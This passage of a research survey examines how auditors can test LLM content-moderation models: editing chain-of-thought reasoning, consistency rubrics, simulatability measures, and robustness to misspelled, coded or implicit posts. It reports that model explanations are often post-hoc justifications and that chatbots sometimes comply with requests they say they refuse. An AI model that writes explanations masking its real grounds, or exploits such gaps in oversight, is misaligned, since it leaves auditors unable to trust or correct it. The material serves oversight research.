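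These results are compatible with Na's. The benchmarks Na used mostly involve judging whether a message is harmful in the everyday sense, and Na expects reasoning to help more with policies that take several steps to apply. The Llama model that Sadhu and colleagues tested could apply swapped limits only when it reasoned first. An auditor should therefore measure the effect of reasoning separately on posts near a policy's exceptions, because a change in 2.5% of verdicts overall could hide a much higher rate there.

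The rate also depends on the model and the task. In their Meta study *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) sampled six answers per example from a general model with 8 billion parameters. On one of Meta's moderation tasks, the answers disagreed on 61 of 677 examples, or 9%.

More reasoning also doesn't always improve verdicts. gpt-oss-safeguard can reason at low, medium or high effort. On a test with written policies, Kazemi Rad and colleagues found that its small version reached an F1 of 86.7 at low effort, 86.6 at medium and only 77.7 at high. It wrote about eight times as much at high effort as at low. The long reasoning may have led the model away from correct verdicts, or some of the long answers may have ended without a usable verdict.

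### Editing or replacing the reasoning

An auditor can test whether the reasoning affects the verdict by stopping the model before it gives a verdict, changing the reasoning, and letting the model continue. Operators can do this with a model whose weights they have, such as gpt-oss-safeguard. The possible results for the Adderall post are as follows.

| Change to the reasoning | Verdict if it depends on the reasoning | Verdict if the model had already decided |
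|---|---|---|
| Sample new reasoning | usually VIOLATION | VIOLATION |
| Reword it, keeping the meaning | VIOLATION | VIOLATION |
| Replace "at a stated price" with "but sells nothing" | SAFE | VIOLATION |
| Insert the reasoning for an allowed post | SAFE | VIOLATION |

Rewording is a control. If it changes the verdict, the model is reacting to the editing itself, so the results of the other edits are hard to interpret.

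Neither of Na's studies edits the reasoning, and such tests seem rare for models that moderate posts. *Seeing the Edit* (2026) reports a closely similar test on two versions of a detector that reasons about whether a photo has been edited. The researchers replaced the reasoning for each of 3,900 images with reasoning the same detector had written about a different photo. Both versions called every image authentic when given the reasoning for an authentic photo. When given the reasoning for an edited photo, one version called every image edited, and the other called 91.0% of the edited images and 87.8% of the authentic ones edited. After the swap, both versions told edited and authentic images apart barely better than chance.

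Resampling could not have shown this dependence. But the inserted text may have contained a conclusion, which the detector could have copied. The detector could also have decided from the image, written reasoning to justify that decision, and then copied the conclusion into its verdict. The verdict would then follow the text even though the detector had decided before writing it. The same problem is likely in moderation, where Liu and colleagues found that the reasoning often contains the conclusion before the model gives its label. The auditor should therefore change a fact in the reasoning and cut the text off before it reaches a conclusion.

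A model might also ignore an edit to its reasoning because it detects the tampering. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found that recent reasoning models detect such changes with only very modest accuracy and struggle to identify what changed. The models were about as good at detecting changes to another model's reasoning as to their own. Detection therefore probably doesn't explain most unchanged verdicts, although moderation models could differ from the general models in that study.

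### Scoring the policy, reasoning and verdict together

An auditor can check explanations already on file for misstated policies and contradictions, which takes less access and effort than editing. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model give each explanation two scores from 1 to 10, one for whether the reasoning applies the policy correctly (*policy grounding*) and one for whether the verdict follows from the reasoning (*decision entailment*). The overall consistency score is a weighted average of the two.

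They distinguish two kinds of mismatch between reasoning and verdict. In *under-enforcement*, the reasoning identifies a harm but the verdict is "safe", as with the "addys" post. In *over-enforcement*, the reasoning supports allowing the content but the verdict is "unsafe". An auditor should count them separately because, if the reasoning was right, under-enforcement leads to false negatives and over-enforcement to false positives.

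ConsisGuard is a moderation model trained to reduce these mismatches. It learns from examples of reasoning that score well on consistency. A second step adjusts internal components associated with the reasoning and the verdict so that they relate to each other as they do in consistent examples. In the 7-billion-parameter version, training raised the average consistency score from 8.02 to 9.39 on prompts and from 8.42 to 9.41 on replies. F1 rose from 69.94 to 81.58 on prompts and from 68.05 to 81.65 on replies. Wang and colleagues report that both kinds of mismatch became less common, but they show this in a chart and don't state the rates in the text.

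The average scores don't show how often the reasoning contradicts the verdict. The scoring instructions give 1 to 3 points for decision entailment when the two reach opposite conclusions. If one answer in ten received 2 points for such a contradiction and the rest received 10, the average would still be 9.2. The same untrained model also scored differently across comparisons, with 8.02 on prompts in one and 8.39 in another.

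A high consistency score may partly reflect how tidily the explanation is written. Wang and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation, a standard method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. It scored 9.65 for consistency on prompts, against 9.36 for ConsisGuard in the same comparison, but its F1 was slightly lower, at 80.69. Still, consistency scores are somewhat informative about errors, because the models' F1 was lower on groups of examples with lower scores.

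Kazemi Rad and colleagues use a more detailed rubric, which an auditor could borrow. A language model grades each part of an explanation from 1 to 5, or 0 if that part is missing. These are the items about the policy and the verdict.

| Item | What earns the lowest grade for a written explanation |
|---|---|
| Scope | describing a different policy or reversing this one |
| Exceptions | ignoring an exception that matters to the case |
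| Specificity | an account that would fit any safety policy |
| Link to the verdict | reasoning that would fit the opposite verdict equally well |
| Deciding factor | naming nothing in the content that settles the case |
| Fidelity | applying a rule the policy lacks, or ignoring one it contains |

The rubric also checks whether the explanation correctly interprets disguised content, so it would catch a model that mistook "addys" for addresses. For a related five-item rubric, one human annotator agreed with the automated grader's pass-or-fail decisions on 85 to 93% of 82 explanations, depending on the item. Most of the explanations passed, which made agreement easier. No rubric of this kind can detect a well-written justification for a verdict the model had already reached, because the grader is given only the text.

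### How training shapes explanations

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that earn a reward. Liu and colleagues used this method to train models on three of Meta's moderation tasks. When the reward depended on the final label, the models' reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Some explanations became nearly empty statements followed by "True" or "False". The rate of factual errors in the reasoning seemed to fall, but mainly because shorter texts contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

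Training the models on example answers first kept their reasoning in the proper form but led to more unsupported claims. The explanations were plausible and well organised but didn't always match the content or the policy. Liu and colleagues describe them as justifications composed to fit the label. Their measurements of length and accuracy support the description of the explanations better than the claim that they were composed to fit the label. Testing that claim would require editing the explanations and checking whether the label changes.

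Adding rewards for the length and quality of the reasoning raised F1 on one of the tasks from 0.49 to 0.61 for one model and from 0.47 to 0.60 for another, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Rewarding length alone helped only the second model, raising its F1 to 0.54. Either a language model or human reviewers judged quality by checking the reasoning against a rubric.

OpenAI chose to put no direct pressure on gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning. Meta's results show a possible drawback of that approach, because a model rewarded for correct labels can end up writing almost no reasoning for an auditor to read. Kazemi Rad and colleagues combine a quality rubric with a reward for the reasoning's effect on the verdict, and good writing can't reduce the penalty for a wrong verdict. Their model gets the highest reward when reasoning corrects a verdict it would otherwise have got wrong, and the largest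 penalty when reasoning changes a right verdict to a wrong one.

The reasoning in a model's training examples may have been written to justify a label that was already known. For ConsisGuard, a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, received the content with its correct label and wrote reasoning to support that label. Na points out that GuardReasoner's training examples also contain reasoning written to support the correct verdict. A model trained on such examples doesn't receive the label when it moderates content, so it may learn to work through the policy. It may equally learn to guess the label early and then write reasoning that fits, and both habits can produce the same text.

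Some developers use explanations for training and then remove them. CoLaGuard, the model in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026), learns from written reasoning and then compresses it into internal steps. It writes no reasoning when it moderates, so an auditor has no explanation to test.

### Predicting a verdict without causing it

An explanation can predict verdicts without causing them. Suppose a model recognises an offer of drugs, chooses the verdict VIOLATION, and only then writes that the post offers drugs for sale. Deleting or editing that sentence would not change the verdict. But an auditor could still use it to correctly predict that the model will flag "Ritalin, ten dollars" and allow a question about switching medication, because the sentence names the feature the model responded to.

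A model's reasoning can also shape its verdicts without making them predictable. The photo detector's verdicts followed its reasoning almost completely, but someone who has read its reasoning about one photo may be unable to predict what it will write about the next. An auditor forecasting verdicts on new posts has the same problem, because the model hasn't yet written its reasoning about them.

The editing test still matters for changed content. In ordinary posts, the word "Adderall" and a price often appear together, so a model that reacts to the drug's name can cite the price every time and seem to explain itself well. In "addys, 5 a pop", the price remains but the familiar name is gone. An auditor relying on the explanation would predict that the model flags the post, but a model that depends on the name might allow it. If editing the price out of the reasoning doesn't change the verdict,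 the auditor has reason to doubt that prediction, but not to discard the explanations. Normalized Simulatability Gain separately measures whether the explanations improve predictions.

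## Measuring how well explanations predict decisions

An explanation can help an auditor predict a model's next verdict even if it didn't cause the last one, so the auditor has to measure that help separately. The standard method is a simulation test. An observer, who can be a person or another language model, reads an input, the model's answer and a changed version of the input, called a *counterfactual*. The observer predicts the model's answer to the changed version, first without the model's explanation of its original answer and then with it. The gain in accuracy measures how much the explanation helps.

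Suppose the marketplace's model flags "20 Adderall left over, five dollars each" and explains that the post offers a prescription drug at a stated price. A changed version of the post reads, "20 Adderall left over, free to whoever collects them." An observer who hasn't seen the explanation may expect another flag because the post still names the drug, while one who has seen it has a reason to predict SAFE because the post no longer states a price. The auditor then runs the changed post in a fresh conversation to see which prediction was right.

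*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proposed this kind of test for language models and called it *counterfactual simulatability*. People who read a model's explanations correctly inferred its yes-or-no answers about 80% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without a comparison, because people might have done as well without the explanations.

An observer may also answer the changed question itself instead of predicting the model's answer, which produces a wrong prediction wherever the model makes a mistake. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, therefore warn their observer that the model is sometimes wrong and that always predicting the correct answer won't work.

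### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express the comparison as a single number, Normalized Simulatability Gain:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 70% to 80%, NSG is (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.33, because the observer gained 10 of the 30 percentage points available. An NSG of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means they didn't help, and a negative value means they made the predictions less accurate.

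NSG is a net figure, so it is the same whether an observer goes from 70 to 80 correct predictions out of 100 by correcting ten mistakes or by correcting 18 and making eight new ones. It also becomes unstable when prediction is already easy. If accuracy falls from 95% to 94%, NSG is −0.20. Verdicts on ordinary posts are often easy to predict, so an auditor would need many pairs of posts to get a reliable figure.

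### Explanations of decisions about fixed attributes

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of inputs from seven datasets. Six datasets are tables of facts about people, such as patients or employees. The researchers turned these facts into short descriptions. A model might read about a patient's age, chest pain and cholesterol and decide whether the patient has heart disease. The seventh dataset contains moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit.

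In the earlier study of decision boundaries, Mayne and colleagues had models write the changed inputs. For its six tables, the newer study instead uses other real records that differ from the original in at most two attributes, which avoids nonsensical cases such as a medically impossible patient. Five language models acted as observers.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
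|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |

The table includes the best and worst of the 18 models. Every model's explanations helped on average, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. The smallest models' explanations helped least, but above a modest size there was no clear trend, and a model with only 4 billion parameters scored highest.

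NSG varied widely by subject. It was 42.8% for predicting diabetes and 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from all the Gemma 3 models made predictions worse, and Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%. In one dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 stayed on course and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. An observer who believed this explanation would have predicted that it would also stay on course when the researchers swapped the men and women, but it swerved.

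Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" when all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in 5 to 15% of cases, depending on the model. The term is a little too strong, because the count includes any cases that all five would also have got wrong without the explanation. Some models also answer the same question differently on different runs, so no explanation could let observers predict every answer. For Qwen 3 32B, an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8%. Observers who read its explanations reached 35.6%, so randomness accounts for some of the shortfall but not most of it.

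Mayne and colleagues also applied the method to ordinary text, using questions that test for social stereotypes, such as whether a professor or a truck driver is incompetent. NSG was 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for both in the main experiment. These questions are the closest in the study to hate-speech moderation in form and subject, and the explanations helped far less than they did with the tables.

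### What the gain consists of

Any sensible explanation might help an observer, even if another model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher on NSG. Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. For an auditor, the more important result is that other models' explanations produced roughly nine tenths of the gain. This suggests that a second model could write useful explanations for a model such as CoPE, provided it agrees with CoPE's verdict. However, the evidence comes mainly from tables of attributes, and two models that agree on one post may still disagree on a version of it written in slang.

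Part of the gain came from correcting a bias in the observers. Without explanations, they too often predicted that a change in the input would change the answer. When the answer stayed the same, Qwen 3 32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without explanations and 20.4% of the time with them. Its accuracy therefore rose by 18.4 points on these unchanged cases, compared with 11.9 points on all cases. Its gain on cases where the answer changed must have been smaller than 11.9 points, and it was zero if about two thirds of the answers stayed the same. The same reasoning applies to the other four observers, which all gained more on unchanged cases than overall.

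This matters because an auditor checking reworded posts is looking for changed verdicts. In the following invented test, the model judged 1,000 original posts correctly, and rewording them didn't change the correct labels, so every changed verdict is an error.

| | Verdict unchanged (900 pairs) | Verdict changed (100 pairs) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer right without explanation | 800 | 40 | 840 |
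| Observer right with explanation | 870 | 30 | 900 |

NSG is (0.90 − 0.84) / (1 − 0.84) = 0.375, higher than any model's average in Mayne's study. But the observer predicted 40 of the 100 errors without the explanations and only 30 with them. An auditor should therefore report accuracy on changed verdicts separately, along with the precision and lift of the error forecast.

Language-model observers can also do well while hardly using the explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), language models predicted the outputs of text classifiers that sorted film reviews, emotions and short biographies. The classifier had got half of the test cases wrong, so an observer that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, observers given only the task and the category names scored above 70%, so they must have predicted at least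 40% of the classifier's mistakes, apparently because the same texts were hard for both the observers and the classifier.

Adding explanations raised the scores only slightly. For one set of biographies, one explanation listed words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against the category "dentist". A more informative one listed "Dentistry" and "teeth" as evidence for it, but observers had the same average score with both. Explicitly telling observers to simulate the classifier generally lowered their scores. The clearest gains were on emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where observers couldn't rely as much on their own judgement.

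Poché and colleagues recommend including extra cases that the model got wrong and using several different observers. In content moderation, an observer that, like the model, takes "addys" to mean addresses would correctly predict SAFE with or without an explanation, but wouldn't recognise it as an error.

### Unexpected behaviour in ordinary use

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations on much less orderly material. It introduced CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated process for finding odd behaviour and its triggers. CHIVE runs a model 30 times on each of tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real chatbot conversations. A second model picks out unexpected behaviour, then runs 5 to 15 experiments in which it edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

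In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code that generated random numbers, and it misstated their range in 26 of 30 replies. The code used the names "max" and "min" for two values that weren't a maximum and a minimum. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 replies.

For each experiment, an observer predicts whether the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. The correct answer is yes if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and no if it moved by at most 15. Karvonen and colleagues asked two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, to explain their own unexpected behaviour. Five observers, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, predicted no better with those explanations than without them.

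The researchers next trained both models on tens of thousands of explanations from CHIVE's investigations. Explanations from the trained models helped the weaker observers but made the stronger ones less accurate. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the models having learned to name specific edits confidently, though they were often wrong. A strong observer can already predict much from the conversation itself, so trusting a wrong explanation can reduce its accuracy more. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that more detailed explanations are better, or that an explanation that helps a small model will help an expert.

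Karvonen and colleagues gave observers three tools that read a model's internal activity. None of the tools led to better predictions than reading the conversation alone, and one lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's AUROC from 0.79 to 0.65.

Some of the failures would have been hard to predict from any plausible explanation. When researchers asked Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it always chose *Phineas and Ferb*. The model cited the show's popularity in its reasoning, but the show was also first on the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only four of 30 replies. An observer who had read the model's reasoning would have expected the order to make no difference. Moderation models that change their verdicts when the operator reorders the rules may have a similar weakness, and their explanations may also omit the effect of order.

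### Human observers and different kinds of explanation

Most of these experiments use language models as observers because people are slow and expensive. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used both people and language models. Models including GPT-4 answered yes-or-no questions that required some general knowledge, and observers predicted the models' answers to follow-up questions. Explanations raised prediction accuracy by an average of about 30 points when the observer was a weaker language model and 15 when it was a stronger one.

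For 28 human volunteers predicting GPT-4's answers, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 5%. That is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Such a large rise in confidence with so little gain in accuracy is dangerous for a moderation team deciding which posts don't need a second look.

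The volunteers' notes help explain the small gain. Volunteers predicted well when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the follow-up question, and poorly when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation hadn't mentioned. Explanations could also distract them. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, concluded that the model would consider police work dangerous, and switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one.

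The language-model observer agreed with the volunteers' predictions only about 60% of the time. An NSG measured with a language model is therefore weak evidence of how much the same explanations would help a human auditor.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared different kinds of explanation. Some were in the model's own words, and others were *feature attributions*, which identify the parts of the input that most affected the answer by altering the input and observing how the answer changes. Three small models answered questions about a passage, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to another question about the same passage. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest gain among the three models, measured by exact matches between the predicted and actual answers.

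| Explanation | Gain in exact matches (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Reasons written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| A fluent rewriting of the attribution | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The step-by-step reasoning seems to have helped mainly by providing information about the passage. Most of the help was not specific to Llama, since its reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points when the observer predicted Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted other models' answers. Reasoning also may not always be the best kind of explanation. In Mayne's study, the short explanations that Qwen 3 models gave to users predicted the models' answers better than their reasoning did, although the reasoning was more than five times as long.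 With gpt-oss-safeguard, an auditor can test both the full reasoning and a short statement of reasons.

Explanations that highlight single words may be more useful for predicting decisions in moderation than in reading comprehension. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines feature attributions for a classifier of toxic comments. For some comments that were flagged but aren't toxic in context, such as a sarcastic remark about a politician looking down on "deplorable masses", the attributions point to one negative or political word. If the classifier does react to that word, we can predict that it will also flag other harmless comments containing it. *Beyond Accuracy* examines errors after they have happened and doesn't test such predictions.

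### Rules that a model states about its refusals

A model can also describe how it handles a whole category of inputs. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) measured whether the rules a chatbot states predict when it will refuse a request. They asked Llama 3.1 8B what it would and wouldn't write in each of ten categories, such as hate speech. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 400 requests near the boundary between harmful and harmless, then predicted Llama's response to each, with and without seeing the relevant rule.

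The untrained model's rules had an NSG of −0.09, so Gemini predicted slightly better without them. In one case, the model said it wouldn't respond to requests involving discrimination, but then agreed to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers. This fits Mittal's finding that chatbots often comply with requests they claim they would refuse.

Pres and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward rules that matched the model's actual responses, which raised NSG to 0.81. Training the responses to match the rules instead cut the model's failures on a benchmark of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%, but lowered NSG to −0.29. Training both together gave an NSG of 0.66. A model can follow its rules more closely without becoming more predictable to an observer, because a vague rule leaves the observer to guess how the model interprets it.

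Without precautions, training tended to produce rules such as "be safe", which are hard to contradict and useless for predicting decisions. Pres and colleagues found that training needs examples on both sides of each rule. If a model complies with every request it sees in training, a vague rule and a precise one fit its behaviour equally well. A developer who wanted a moderation model to describe its rule on drugs accurately would therefore need posts that the model flags and similar posts that it allows.

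Training can make a model's stated rules far more predictive, but this result came from favourable conditions. Eight of the ten categories had appeared in training, although the 400 requests were new. Pres and colleagues didn't test deliberately adversarial requests, and they expect the method to miss rare behaviour. The experiment also concerns a chatbot's own refusals, and the chatbot may follow different rules when it judges other people's posts.

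### Why the results differ

| Test | Input | Choice of cases | NSG of untrained explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues, main test | mostly fixed attributes | sampled from datasets | 11 to 37% |
| Mayne and colleagues, stereotypes | short texts | edits by a language model | 3 to 9% |
| Hong and Roth, human observers | general-knowledge questions | seven kinds of edit | about 5% |
| Pres and colleagues | requests to a chatbot | written to be borderline | −9% |
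| Karvonen and colleagues | open conversations | behaviour that seemed unexpected | no gain |

Both studies tested Qwen3-8B, so the choice of model doesn't explain the contrast between Mayne's and Karvonen's results. Qwen3-8B's explanations reached an NSG of 29% on Mayne's tests but didn't help Karvonen's observers. The model reasoned before answering only in Mayne's study, but the Gemma 3 models scored as high as 36.5% on Mayne's tests without such reasoning.

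Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks account for the difference. The heart disease descriptions have nine attributes, so an observer who reads an explanation listing the three most important ones can infer that changes to those are likely to matter and changes to the others aren't. An open conversation has no fixed set of attributes. The decisive detail can be a variable's name or a show's position in a list, and an explanation is unlikely to cover every detail that someone might edit.

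The choice of test cases also affects how accurate a model's explanations appear. In a random sample, the obvious reason for a decision is often the real one, so a model that gives the obvious reason will often be right. CHIVE deliberately collects behaviour that seemed odd to the investigator, where the obvious reason is more likely to be wrong. A method that succeeds on simple tests may also do less well on more general ones. Karvonen and colleagues note that Hase and Potts's training method gained 35 points on questions with planted hints but only two on ordinary benchmark questions.

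Whether an explanation mentions what changed seems to matter more than how much of the input changed. The size of the change did matter in Mayne's study, where NSG for Qwen 3 32B fell steadily as the limit on changed attributes rose from one to five. But many of CHIVE's edits were tiny, and explanations still didn't help predict their effects.

### Evidence on moderation models

A limited search found no studies that measure how well a moderation model's explanations predict its errors, though such studies may exist. The closest work is about whether explanations help people moderate content.

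In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), moderators judged posts using structured explanations that marked elements such as the target of an attack. The researchers planted mistakes in some explanations, for example by deleting the mark showing that a post quoted a hateful phrase to disagree with it. The moderators worked faster with structured explanations, but they weren't asked to predict the model's next verdict. *BiasX* (2023) similarly compares people's judgements of toxic posts when they are given no explanation, a brief one, one written by experts or one written by a model.

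*Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"* (2023) comes closer to a simulation test because it shows moderators a version of a tweet edited so that a hate-speech classifier reverses its verdict. One automatic tool distorted the tweets' meaning or produced nonsense, and ChatGPT changed the tweets too much, so the researchers wrote the edits by hand. Anyone running a simulation test on posts will face the same problem, since an observer can't learn much from an edited post that no real user would write.

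There is no direct evidence of how well explanations predict moderation errors on changed posts, so any estimate is an inference. Moderation resembles Mayne's main test in that the model chooses between two answers and its policy names a limited number of relevant facts, such as whether the post offers something, what it offers and whether an exception applies. If a changed post alters one of those facts, an explanation that mentions the fact could help an observer about as much as explanations did with patients and employees.

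Rewording, slang and disguise usually don't change those facts. Whether the model flags "addys, 5 a pop, hmu" depends on whether it recognises the drug's name, which its explanation of the original Adderall post doesn't address. This case is much more like the renamed variables in Karvonen's study. Errors are also a selected group, because they are the cases where the model doesn't do what its policy leads a reader to expect. For posts that change only in wording, the most likely gain is therefore close to zero, and there is some risk that a convincing explanation of the original verdict makes the auditor too confident about the next one.

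An auditor can check this inference by running the simulation test separately on two sets of posts. In the first, each edit changes a fact that the policy mentions, for example by removing the price. In the second, each edit changes only the wording. If explanations improve predictions on the first set but not the second, the auditor can use them to forecast how the model will handle exceptions and borderline offers, but will need other evidence to forecast whether it will correctly classify posts that use new slang.

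## Reworded and deliberately disguised posts

Suppose a film club's forum has this rule: "Posts may not reveal how a film ends. Posts may say whether the ending is good." After a screening, a member writes, "The gardener stole the necklace." The post breaks the rule, and would still break it if reworded. People reword posts both innocently and to get past a filter, and different kinds of rewording cause different problems for a moderation model.

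### Four kinds of rewording

These versions of the post are invented. Members of the forum have nicknamed the gardener Tulip.

| Change | Post | Verdict the policy implies | Could the policy warn of an error? | Could an explanation warn of one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "It was the gardener who walked off with the jewels." | VIOLATION | no | yes, if past explanations depend on particular words |
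| Altered spelling or spacing | "The gard ener stole the neklace." | VIOLATION | no | yes, if it gets the word wrong |
| Coded word | "Tulip stole the necklace." | VIOLATION | only if it lists the nickname | yes, if it takes Tulip for something else |
| Meaning left implicit | "Hide your necklaces when that gardener is around." | VIOLATION if the rule covers hints | yes, if it is unclear about hints | yes, if it considers only the literal meaning |

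A careful reader who understands the post has no doubt about the verdict in the first three versions, but two careful readers could disagree about whether the hint reveals the ending. The forum could settle this by adding "directly or by hinting" to its rule, so the policy text is most useful for this last kind of rewording.

### Why policies seldom warn of misreadings

Policies classify posts by meaning. According to the definitions quoted in *Policy Over Purpose*, Llama Guard 3's hate category covers content that "demeans or dehumanizes people", and OpenAI's moderation service covers content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate". Neither definition depends on spelling or word choice. A model has to work out what a post means before it can apply them. Disguise interferes with that step, and the definitions give no information about how well a model does it.

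An operator could add the sentence "Treat misspelled and coded words as the words they stand for." That would make the right verdict clear, but it wouldn't identify Tulip. A glossary would, and the auditor could then forecast that the model will catch listed nicknames more often than unlisted ones, though that forecast would hold only until members chose a new nickname.

Anyone who remembers how much less often Mittal's chatbots refused altered requests could predict, without reading the policy, that disguise will cause some errors.

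### The restatement check

A model's explanation can reveal a misreading because the model often restates the post before applying the rule. For "Tulip stole the necklace", the forum's model might write, "The post is about a necklace with a tulip design. It doesn't reveal the ending," and return SAFE. The model would have misread the post but applied the rule correctly to its misreading.

The auditor can check the restatement separately from the verdict.

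| | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement right | no sign of a problem | the model probably misapplied the rule |
| Restatement wrong | the model was lucky, or other words in the post were enough | the model probably misread the post |

A wrong restatement comes too late to predict the verdict on the same post, but the auditor can use it to predict that the model will miss other spoilers about Tulip. To predict the verdict on the post itself, the auditor can ask the model in a separate conversation to put the post into plain words, then record a prediction before running the moderation test. A correct restatement is weaker evidence than a wrong one, because a model may work out a nickname when asked what a post means but not when moderating it.

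However, a fluent explanation may hide the misreading. The model could have written, "The writer comments on the film's jewellery. The rule forbids only revealing the ending, and nothing here gives away what happens to any character." This is as wrong as the first explanation but more persuasive, and a moderator who had never heard the nickname would have little reason to doubt it. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the explanation alone, because explanations in Hong and Roth's experiment raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy.

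The objection matters less in an audit that pairs each disguised post with its plain original. The auditor can remove the verdicts and the discussion of the rule, then ask someone to compare the restatements of the two posts. If one mentions a theft and the other a tulip design, the difference will be clear however well they are written. A restatement such as "The post comments on the film" is too vague to be right or wrong, so the auditor should count it as uninformative. The objection applies in full on a live site when nobody knows the plain version of a newly coded post.

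Feature attributions for single words don't misrepresent a post's meaning. In the case studies in *Beyond Accuracy*, the attributions for toxic comments that a classifier missed were weak and spread over many words. This pattern would be a useful warning if it were rare among harmless comments, but the study doesn't measure how common it is among them.

### From HateCheck to commercial services

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck* to test hate-speech classifiers on one kind of language at a time. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people from 16 organisations that work on online hate, then wrote 29 tests containing 3,728 short examples. Eighteen tests contain hateful text and 11 contain harmless text that resembles it. Five annotators labelled each example, and the researchers kept only those that at least four labelled as intended. The results below are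 for Perspective API and two versions of BERT, an earlier kind of language model, trained on different hate-speech datasets.

| Type of text | Correct label | Perspective | BERT models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit hatred of a group | hateful | 98.6% | 88.6–90.7% |
| Hatred phrased as a question or opinion | hateful | 98.5–99.3% | 75.0–85.7% |
| Implicit derogation | hateful | 85.0% | 61.4–71.4% |
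| Five kinds of altered spelling or spacing | hateful | 68.2–88.7% | 37.6–69.9% |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | not hateful | 15.6% | 26.6–32.9% |
| Denying a hateful claim | not hateful | 3.8% | 12.0–12.8% |

HateCheck defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group or at people for belonging to one. Someone who read that definition could have listed "No immigrant deserves to die" as a likely false positive, because it uses hateful vocabulary without abusing anyone. The definition doesn't help predict errors on the misspellings. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the method to ten languages and adapted the spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin. The original HateCheck study collected no explanations, so it can't show whether they would have changed when the verdicts did.

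*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) audited commercial moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Perspective, using about five million queries in 2024. On Civil Comments, where most of the hate is explicit, the services missed 2% to 28% of hateful comments. On ToxiGen, a largely machine-written dataset of implicit hate, they missed 33% to 75%. OpenAI's 33% is probably too low, since the accuracy reported for the same test implies about 54%. The datasets also differ in length and origin, so rewording doesn't account for the whole gap.

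The researchers also read 1,086 of the missed texts and recorded a likely reason for each. Depending on the service, implicit hate accounted for 19 to 28% of them, an unusual name for the target group for 8 to 15%, and altered spelling for 0 to 3%. The researchers judged that another 7 to 12% weren't hateful, so the service had been right about those. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that altered spelling is less of a challenge for these services, but it would also account for few misses if the datasets contained few such texts, even if the services missed all of them.

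The services returned scores without reasons, so Hartmann and colleagues computed how much each word contributed to a score. They did this only for errors, so nobody can compare the results with those for correct verdicts. They found that words such as "gay" and "jews" contributed to false positives, while "lucky" and "health" contributed to misses. In a separate test, they swapped group names in otherwise identical sentences. Replacing a majority-group term with "gay" raised the hate score by 0.24 on average.

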